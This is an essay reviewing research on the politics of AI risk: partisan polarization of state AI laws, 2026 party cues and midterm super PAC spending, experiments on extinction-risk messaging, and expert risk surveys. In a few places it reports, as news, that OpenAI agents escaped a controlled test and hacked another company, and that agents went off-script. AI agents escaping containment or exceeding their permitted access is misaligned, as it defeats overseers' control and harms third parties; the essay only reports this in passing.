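Unusually, researchers studied the politics of AI before the parties had settled positions on it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced how three states passed laws on AI between 2019 and 2022. They name four partisan triggers, features of a debate that can start a conflict between the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls under.

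Legislators mostly agreed about the problem. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one calling them easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to oversee AI. Formal government regulation was favoured by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and most other Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support giving government more staff and expertise in AI. Attitudes to particular uses of AI followed older disputes about crime and defence. For example, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

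The laws show how the triggers work in practice.

| State and year | What the law covered | What supporters stressed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | AI that reviews video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
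| Illinois, 2021 | An addition to the 2019 law | Reporting applicants' race, to detect bias | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | AI in insurance | Discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition in policing and schools | Several risks, including bias | Support from some Republicans |

Idaho is the clearest case of a sponsor avoiding an issue that could divide legislators by party. The Republican sponsor's bill originally required proof that the software courts use in bail decisions was free of bias. Opponents denied that such bias existed or called it theoretical, so he argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the data, and passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which would lose business if courts used software to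 release more people without bail, also helped the bill. Companies that AI threatens can persuade Republicans to support regulation.

Colorado's legislature reacted very differently to an insurance bill and, a year later, a facial recognition bill. Insurance companies and business groups testified against the insurance bill, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics took part. For the facial recognition bill, six academics supplied evidence, all in favour of restrictions, and only two witnesses spoke against it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter.

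Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind such successes subsystem shopping: placing a new issue in whichever policy area has the most favorable politics. They warn that some of the agreement may be shallow. A notification rule may win votes from Republicans who want to prevent stronger regulation and from Democrats who see the rule as a first step towards it.

The evidence has large gaps. Only 129 (about 2%) of the 7,355 legislators the researchers emailed took part, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented. A sample this small could easily miss a party difference of 10 points, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the parties agreed exactly. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, which leaves out any that partisan conflict killed, and none of the debate was about extinction.

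If the triggers work the same way for extinction, the parties should agree fairly easily on the danger, because losing control of an AI system is a new problem on which neither has an old position. Remedies are harder to agree on, because a licensing agency or an enforced pause is the kind of formal regulation most Republican legislators did not want. Polls from 2026 largely fit this pattern. The parties nearly agree on human control but differ by more than 20 points on whether government has regulated too little. Climate opinion in Western Europe also divided more over costs than over danger, but in the United States, belief in the danger divided as well.

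### Who gains and who loses, in two countries

Borwein and colleagues think AI has more potential to divide voters than the early bipartisan votes suggest. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI, then grouped the respondents using latent class analysis, the method behind the Six Americas. A significant portion saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of adding to them. People with these beliefs tended to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit these differences.

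This is compatible with AP-NORC's finding that both parties want to protect workers. Both sides can share that aim while one wants to keep truck drivers in their jobs and the other wants to retrain them.

Canada is a useful addition because Trump and American campaign money explain little about its voters. If the partisan pattern is as strong among Canadians alone, it must come from something older than the events of September, such as existing views on the left and right about business and labour. Left–right politics was also less closely linked to climate scepticism in Canada than in the United States, so it would be informative if AI divided voters equally in both countries. However, the study concerns economic winners and losers, and people's views on those may have little to do with whether they fear losing control of AI.

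### Party cues in September 2026

Climate opinion divided after politicians took sides, and in September politicians began openly taking sides on AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned of world-ending consequences if AI grew out of control. On September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported one. More than 1,000 AI researchers had already signed a statement supporting a slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026).

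Trump replied the next day, during a golf tournament in Ireland. He said "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. He also said "we can put guardrails" but did not describe any (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later he called the fear of AI a hoax. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described his position as "all gas, no brakes" and thought federal agreement on regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

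Unlike Republicans in the Kyoto dispute of 1997, Trump was answering company executives rather than leading Democrats, so the theory that Republicans react against Democratic messages explains his position poorly. But that same weekend Barack Obama urged his party to campaign on AI, as reported in *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also tied the warnings to a political side. He said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that Republicans see as hostile to the industry because they focus on existential risk and favour government controls. Coxon said he had acted alone.

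Not all Republican voters had adopted Trump's position on AI when polled on September 15 and 16. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, and almost none were unsure. On his AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. These undecided Republicans could still move towards the president's view if he repeats it often enough, as strong partisans did in 1997. Or they may be unsure because they have noticed that he disagrees with them. In the poll, 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation, but only 28% thought Trump did.

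Some conservatives have dissented in public. Andrew Day, a senior editor at *The American Conservative*, wrote in *The Left Is Right About AI* (2026) that he was embarrassed to agree with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein about the danger. He called autonomous AI agents going off-script an "established fact", citing an incident involving OpenAI that lasted several months. He saw a consensus forming on the right that such worries are "dumb if not dastardly". At his own magazine, a fellow senior editor agrees with him, but the executive director and regular contributors do not.

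Day had to overcome the kind of pressure that Kahan describes. He had used Klein as a foil for years, so agreeing with him on AI lost him some standing with his readers and colleagues. A reader with less interest in AI would have little reason to accept a similar loss. If Benegal and Scruggs's experiment on climate corrections is a guide, Republicans should find Day more persuasive than Klein, as long as they still see Day as one of their own.

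### Super PACs, data centres and the midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

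Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

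The contest closest to a referendum on AI safety was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a candidate who supported it and one who did not. Because only Democrats took part, the result also cannot show whether the parties differ.

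Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash from both parties had led the super PACs to change tactics by October. In the general election, Leading the Future spent most of its money on safe seats. Two groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

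White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. The result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, partly because about $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The election also gave Democrats control of Congress, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Most of the Republicans in close races whom either AI network supported lost, including those backed by Public First, but Republicans would have lost many of those seats whatever the AI groups had done.

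Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models, were a much bigger issue for voters than AI safety. People in both parties complain that the centres take up farmland, use scarce water and raise electricity bills. On election day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow says anger about them helped Democrats win.

The Annenberg surveys suggest that opposition to local data centres should not be counted as support for AI safety campaigns. Between the spring and the summer, this opposition rose by about 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly. If fear of AI had been driving the opposition, the two would probably have risen together. Someone can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill and still think AI is harmless. Few voters made AI a priority either, with only 6% listing it as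 one of their top two issues in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

### Whether partisan allies are a danger

AI Impacts and others want campaigners to have allies in both parties, because a cause associated with one party may lose support in the other. Sacks's remarks show how this could happen. Once Republicans regard safety groups as hostile, they will take a warning from one of those groups as a sign of its politics and may stop asking whether the warning is true. Even Day, who agrees with Klein, wrote that being on the same side gave him pause.

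One could reply that a cause this popular will survive having partisan supporters, and that refusing help from enthusiastic Democrats wastes time campaigners may not have. Opinion on data centres supports this argument. Republican opposition to them rose from 39% to 54% in four months, even though Trump kept promoting them throughout the summer and Democratic candidates attacked them. Similarly, Republicans did not think much worse of Anthropic than Democrats did after its quarrel with a Republican president, at least as of May.

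But a data centre raises bills and takes up land, so a Republican who lives near one can judge it without help from the president. She has no such experience of an AI takeover, so she has to rely on someone else's judgement. In 1997, the people who said they knew least about global warming moved furthest towards their party's position. Popularity did not keep climate policy from dividing the parties either. Most strong Republicans still wanted limits on air pollution by business after the Kyoto campaign, but the parties moved far apart on climate change anyway.

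A cause can also stay popular while becoming harder to turn into law. Suppose each party has half the voters, and 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support an AI safety bill, for 75% overall. A famous Democrat then campaigns for it, and support rises to 90% among Democrats but falls to 45% among Republicans. Overall support is still 67.5%, but Republican legislators now have a reason to vote against the bill.

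Although Democrats control Congress, a federal law that Trump opposes would still need many Republican votes, because he can veto bills until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. States that Democrats run depend less on Republican votes. Colorado passed its 2021 insurance law without Republican support, so accepting help from a divisive Democrat would do much less harm to campaigners there than to campaigners for a federal law.

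## What warnings of AI extinction do to opinion

People who warn about AI also have to decide whether to mention extinction. Some critics think the subject distracts from the harm AI already does. Some people who fear extinction think the subject puts listeners off and would rather talk about jobs and children. The few experiments on these questions have measured different things.

Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may find the warning more persuasive than other messages, raise her estimate of the risk, support a federal agency to license AI, or write to her senator. As with climate messages, none of these responses guarantees another. For example, a reader who raises her estimate from 2% to 5% might still oppose the agency because she doubts it could control AI.

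### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case to *Nature*'s in *Scientific American* the same year, and complained that too much AI research comes from companies and the academics they fund. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits the technology companies.

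Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make the public care less about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

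The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Whichever headlines people read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

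This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers care less about bias or job loss. But the critics were also concerned about how newspapers, funders and governments divide their limited space, money and time, which a survey of readers cannot test. A Senate committee with one week for hearings on AI, for example, has to choose which risks to cover, even though a reader can worry about both kinds.

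### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

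Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose one message as the most compelling 1,050 times and as the least compelling 700 times, a simple score would be the difference divided by the number of appearances, (1,050 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or +10%. A message that people chose equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children scored almost as high and varied least. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

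The method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. But the scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any of the 18 messages made people more likely to sign a petition. There was no control group, and nobody had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd line about an AI therapist was enough to lower the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

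Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead people to political action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI warnings. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced opinion and policy. They explain its influence by noting that many viewers remembered bombed cities. This supports the third reason but not the first, since nuclear war reminds people of death as forcefully as AI extinction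 does. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction also did better than warnings of extinction in their test, so the size of the disaster may not be what puts people off.

If extinction feels too remote, a campaign could help people imagine it in their own lives instead of changing the subject. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. They tested it on two subjects unrelated to AI risk, cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). About a third of the participants in each experiment wrote such a story, a third read an expert's story, and the rest wrote about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The expert's story in the science experiment was about a girl who recovered from cancer, so it did not describe the same danger as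 the participants' stories. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing one's own made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the science experiment and 0.38 in the satellite experiment. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 in the satellite experiment but only 0.16 in the science experiment. A campaign could probably make an AI takeover feel more personal, but people would not necessarily support regulation as a result.

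### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful one covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

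The fearful article raised estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. In the control group, 2% of people gave the highest possible rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. That article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, but readers found it less credible than the others.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The articles ranked differently on this question, with support highest after the hopeful one, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The differences between the articles could be due to chance, but the pattern is roughly what Witte's theory of fear appeals would predict, since frightened people also need to believe that the remedy will work.

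The fearful and hopeful articles slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it. Johanna did not check whether they followed through, and warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm predictions. She also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could explain the results.

An American experiment conducted in 2024 and published in 2025 tested a warning about everyday harms. About 880 people read a mock news article on AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education. About 830 read a matching article on its benefits, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and support for developing it by 0.67, but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The benefit article raised expectations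 by 0.40 and did not reduce support for regulation.

Those effects may be somewhat overstated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. The results still suggest that a warning can make people much more pessimistic about AI without greatly increasing their support for regulation, possibly because many already wanted it.

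### An evening at Harvard

One study followed the audience of a live talk instead of giving people something to read. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions.

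*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the event's audience. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of them gave the same answer both times.

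| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 89 people had chosen to attend a talk about the book, and 93% of them already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 70% among American voters in 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A more sceptical audience would have more room to change its views but might also resist the message more, so the size of the change in this group doesn't tell us what to expect in another.

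The survey also had no control group. Some people may revise a hard estimate simply because they are asked twice. Others may give the answer they think the speaker wants, though the survey was anonymous. Without a similar group that answered twice but heard a different talk, Kestin and Soares cannot separate these influences from the effect of the arguments.

The result is also uncertain because another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk had more reason to leave early. The estimates of these 40 would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise among the 89. That seems unlikely, but a smaller fall would still have reduced the overall rise. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, and in the climate experiments with such a follow-up, most gains had faded.

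### Which study measured which response

| Study | Whether the message persuades | Estimate of risk | Support for policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Extinction came last of six themes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Not measured | Up 0.25 to 0.28 points out of 5 after extinction headlines | Measured, but not in the main results | Petition, but not in the main results |
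| Johanna | Fearful article less credible | Up, most after the fearful article | Up for an agency after all three articles; pause highest after the fearful one | Intentions up slightly |
| American articles on benefits or risks | Not measured | Expected effects of AI 0.80 points worse out of 7 after the article on risks | Up 0.21 points for regulation | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Not measured | Up 6 points out of 100, with no control group | Global priority only: 93% to 96% | Not measured |

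Messages about extinction do worse than others when people compare them (first column), but reading about extinction still raises people's estimates of risk (second column). Both findings can be true because a person may prefer a message about her job and still learn something from one about extinction. The evidence in the last column is very thin, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to build a movement.

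### Audience segments for AI

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people easiest to mobilize, using a Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Two of the researchers work at the foundation. Respondents placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions, and a statistical model similar to the one behind the Six Americas sorted them into 20 segments.

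People in five of those segments both worry about AI and tend to take civic action, and the paper recommends two of these segments in particular. *Tech-Positive Urbanites*, an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, often go to protests, and use AI enthusiastically. They are also twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. *World Guardians*, about 31 million people, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

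It makes sense to look for volunteers in these groups, but people who already protest and sign petitions would be easier to recruit to almost any cause. Nobody has tested whether a message written for World Guardians works better on them than a general one, and the climate evidence for such tailoring is weak. The segments would also be hard to find using ordinary marketing data, because demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI, according to Clearer Thinking. A movement built on socially progressive people might also soon look partisan.

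### Worry, resignation and protest

Many more people say they fear AI than act on that fear. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Four months later, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest yet. The article argues that the warnings of September 2026 raised belief in the danger but did not change behaviour.

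The London march took place six months before the warnings, so it cannot show how people responded to them. The article also notes that AI was missing from Gallup's March 2026 list of national worries, but Gallup chose the 16 items on that list, so people had no chance to name AI. Five weeks is also a short time to build a movement. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said that every protest had been bigger than the last.

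People can use AI and still sincerely fear it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week. One person giving up a chatbot would not noticeably change the risk, so a worried person has little reason to stop.

It is harder to tell how many people have given up. In Trippenbach and colleagues' research, people described technological change as something that happens to them, which sounds like resignation. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. These preparations are a form of action, but they protect only one household and don't change policy. Pollsters mostly ask how concerned people are about AI, and a resigned person and an angry one can give the same answer. Climate surveys that include a question about whether it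 is already too late would be a useful model.

Many more people support slowing AI down than campaign for it. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

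### What real incidents changed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Concern then rose sharply on some survey questions but not on others.

Concern about extinction was flat at first. In April 2023, 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023), and in November YouGov found 43%. Between then and September 2026, the share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some of that rise may have come before the incidents, since almost three years separate the polls. The question is also ambiguous, because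 a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still be concerned about it.

Opinion of AI in general moved less. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

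The incidents and the insiders' warnings also came too close together for polls to separate their effects. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* attributes its timing to a week of warnings, but British readers had also heard about the incidents.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous statements about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. They caution that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting interest. Journalists at The Argument also think opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. In their polling, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

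### Whether to lead with jobs or with extinction

One reason to lead with everyday harms is that people already have them in mind. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota worries most about self-driving trucks taking his job. Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about such harms to produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A scandal over chatbots and teenagers, for example, might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers.

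People who worry mainly about extinction can object that this strategy is risky. The same scandal might lead only to age limits on chatbots, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, and retraining truck drivers would do nothing to keep AI under human control. The strategy is strongest when one remedy addresses both the everyday problem and the catastrophic one, as audits do much better than job protection.

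A second reply is that candour preserves trust. If a campaign talks about jobs while its leaders mainly fear extinction, opponents can accuse it of hiding its motives, and Trippenbach and colleagues have published their reasoning, which opponents can quote. Sincerity is already in doubt, since only about half of Americans in a Politico poll thought that the AI leaders who issue warnings believe them. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in those leaders. But candour may also reduce credibility, since Johanna's readers found the fearful article harder to believe. No experiment has compared the two risks.

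The extinction message came last in October 2025, before AI agents had escaped a test and the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. It sounded like science fiction then and might do better now, at least among liberals. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners need not choose a single subject, because people who read about extinction still worried about immediate harms. A campaigner could start with the truck driver's job and say in the same speech that she also fears extinction.

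## Whether AI warnings can rest on expert agreement

Campaigners who mention extinction could cite experts, as climate campaigners did with the 97% figure. Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more work on safety, and the typical one gives extinction a small but real chance. They agree much less about how large that chance is, when very powerful AI will arrive, and whether anyone should stop building it.

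### From priorities to remedies

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It read in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*. Americans also agreed with the statement, by 59% to 26%. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36% of those who disagreed thought other problems mattered more, often climate change.

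Surveys are better evidence of expert agreement than signatures because they also count people who disagree. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, DailyAI reported. The survey asked about the chance of extinction or something similar in four differently worded questions, and the median answer was 5% on three and 10% on the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

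Newer estimates come from a panel of 339 experts introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a threshold well short of extinction. The median estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

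| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could accept every number in this table and still disagree about the overall risk. If only these two scenarios were possible, an expert who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. One who gave it a 90% chance would get 9.2%.

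Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance. In the spring of 2026, the median panelist in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) saw an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it around 2050. The range around that date was wide, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2065. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

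The companies may still be right. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the survey closed. Forecasts also change quickly, so a campaign that cited an expert date would soon have to update it. Researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved one to five decades earlier between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

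Experts also agree less as the proposed remedy becomes more drastic. A Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they wanted more regulation, as the public did. In October 2025 hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists went further and called for a suspension of efforts to build artificial general intelligence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). In a July 2026 statement, AI company employees asked only for the means to slow down.

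### Who counts as an expert

Climate scientists are the obvious people to ask about the cause of global warming. *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that AI risk has no equivalent group of experts. People who build AI systems are good at improving them, which is a different skill from forecasting their effects on the world. People who study extinction for a living have thought about it more, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried.

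Estimates of AI risk can differ tenfold depending on who is asked. Before Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at about 50%. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher said 5%. Surveys also vary in their requirements for counting someone as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) accepted anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience.

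Survey results depend as much on the question as on who is asked. In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London asked people who had published AI papers what one thing most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs, and 4% alignment and control, which means making sure AI systems do what people want. And 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

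O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% figure to counter the focus on speculative dangers. But that figure is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, since a researcher who gives that estimate may worry more about harms she considers certain. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and they did so two years before AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

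O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and point out that the group behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in that survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the true median among researchers could be lower than the survey's.

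### Why AI has no 97% figure

The 97% figure is the share of climate scientists who accept a finding about what has caused warming so far. The 5% figure is the median researcher's estimate of the probability of a future event, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. Climate scientists would agree much less closely if asked for the probability that warming will destroy civilization.

Landrum and Slater point out that "scientific consensus" has several meanings, from a majority vote to agreement across the published research. To report how many experts agree about AI risk, a campaigner would have to choose a probability and count the researchers whose forecasts reach it. In the 2023 survey, at least half of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more, but only 38% put it at 10% or more. A campaigner could therefore truthfully say either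 that most AI researchers see at least a 1 in 20 chance or that most put the chance below 1 in 10.

A median can also hide disagreement. Answers of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% have the same median as answers of 0%, 0%, 5%, 30% and 90%. The researchers' actual answers were more like the second set. On one of the extinction questions, the median was 5% but the average was 16.2%, because some researchers gave much higher figures.

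An accurate message would name the group, the event and the date, as in "In a 2026 survey, the typical AI expert thought AI would probably cause a disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage." The median expert on the forecasting panel put the chance of such a disaster at 62%, compared with 35% for the median member of the public. An accurate message about extinction would be weaker: "In 2023, half of AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, though their answers varied widely."

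*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) overstates expert agreement when it asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from AI pose a significant threat. It cites the 2023 statement and the 38% figure, but if 38% put the chance at 10% or more, 62% put it lower. One could reasonably judge even a 5% chance of extinction to be a significant threat, but the survey did not ask researchers whether they did.

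Accurate figures might also reassure people. About half of Americans already considered extinction at least somewhat likely in 2025, so a median of 5% could seem low. Experts are also more hopeful about AI overall than the public is. On the forecasting panel, 57.5% expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Experiments that told people about expert views

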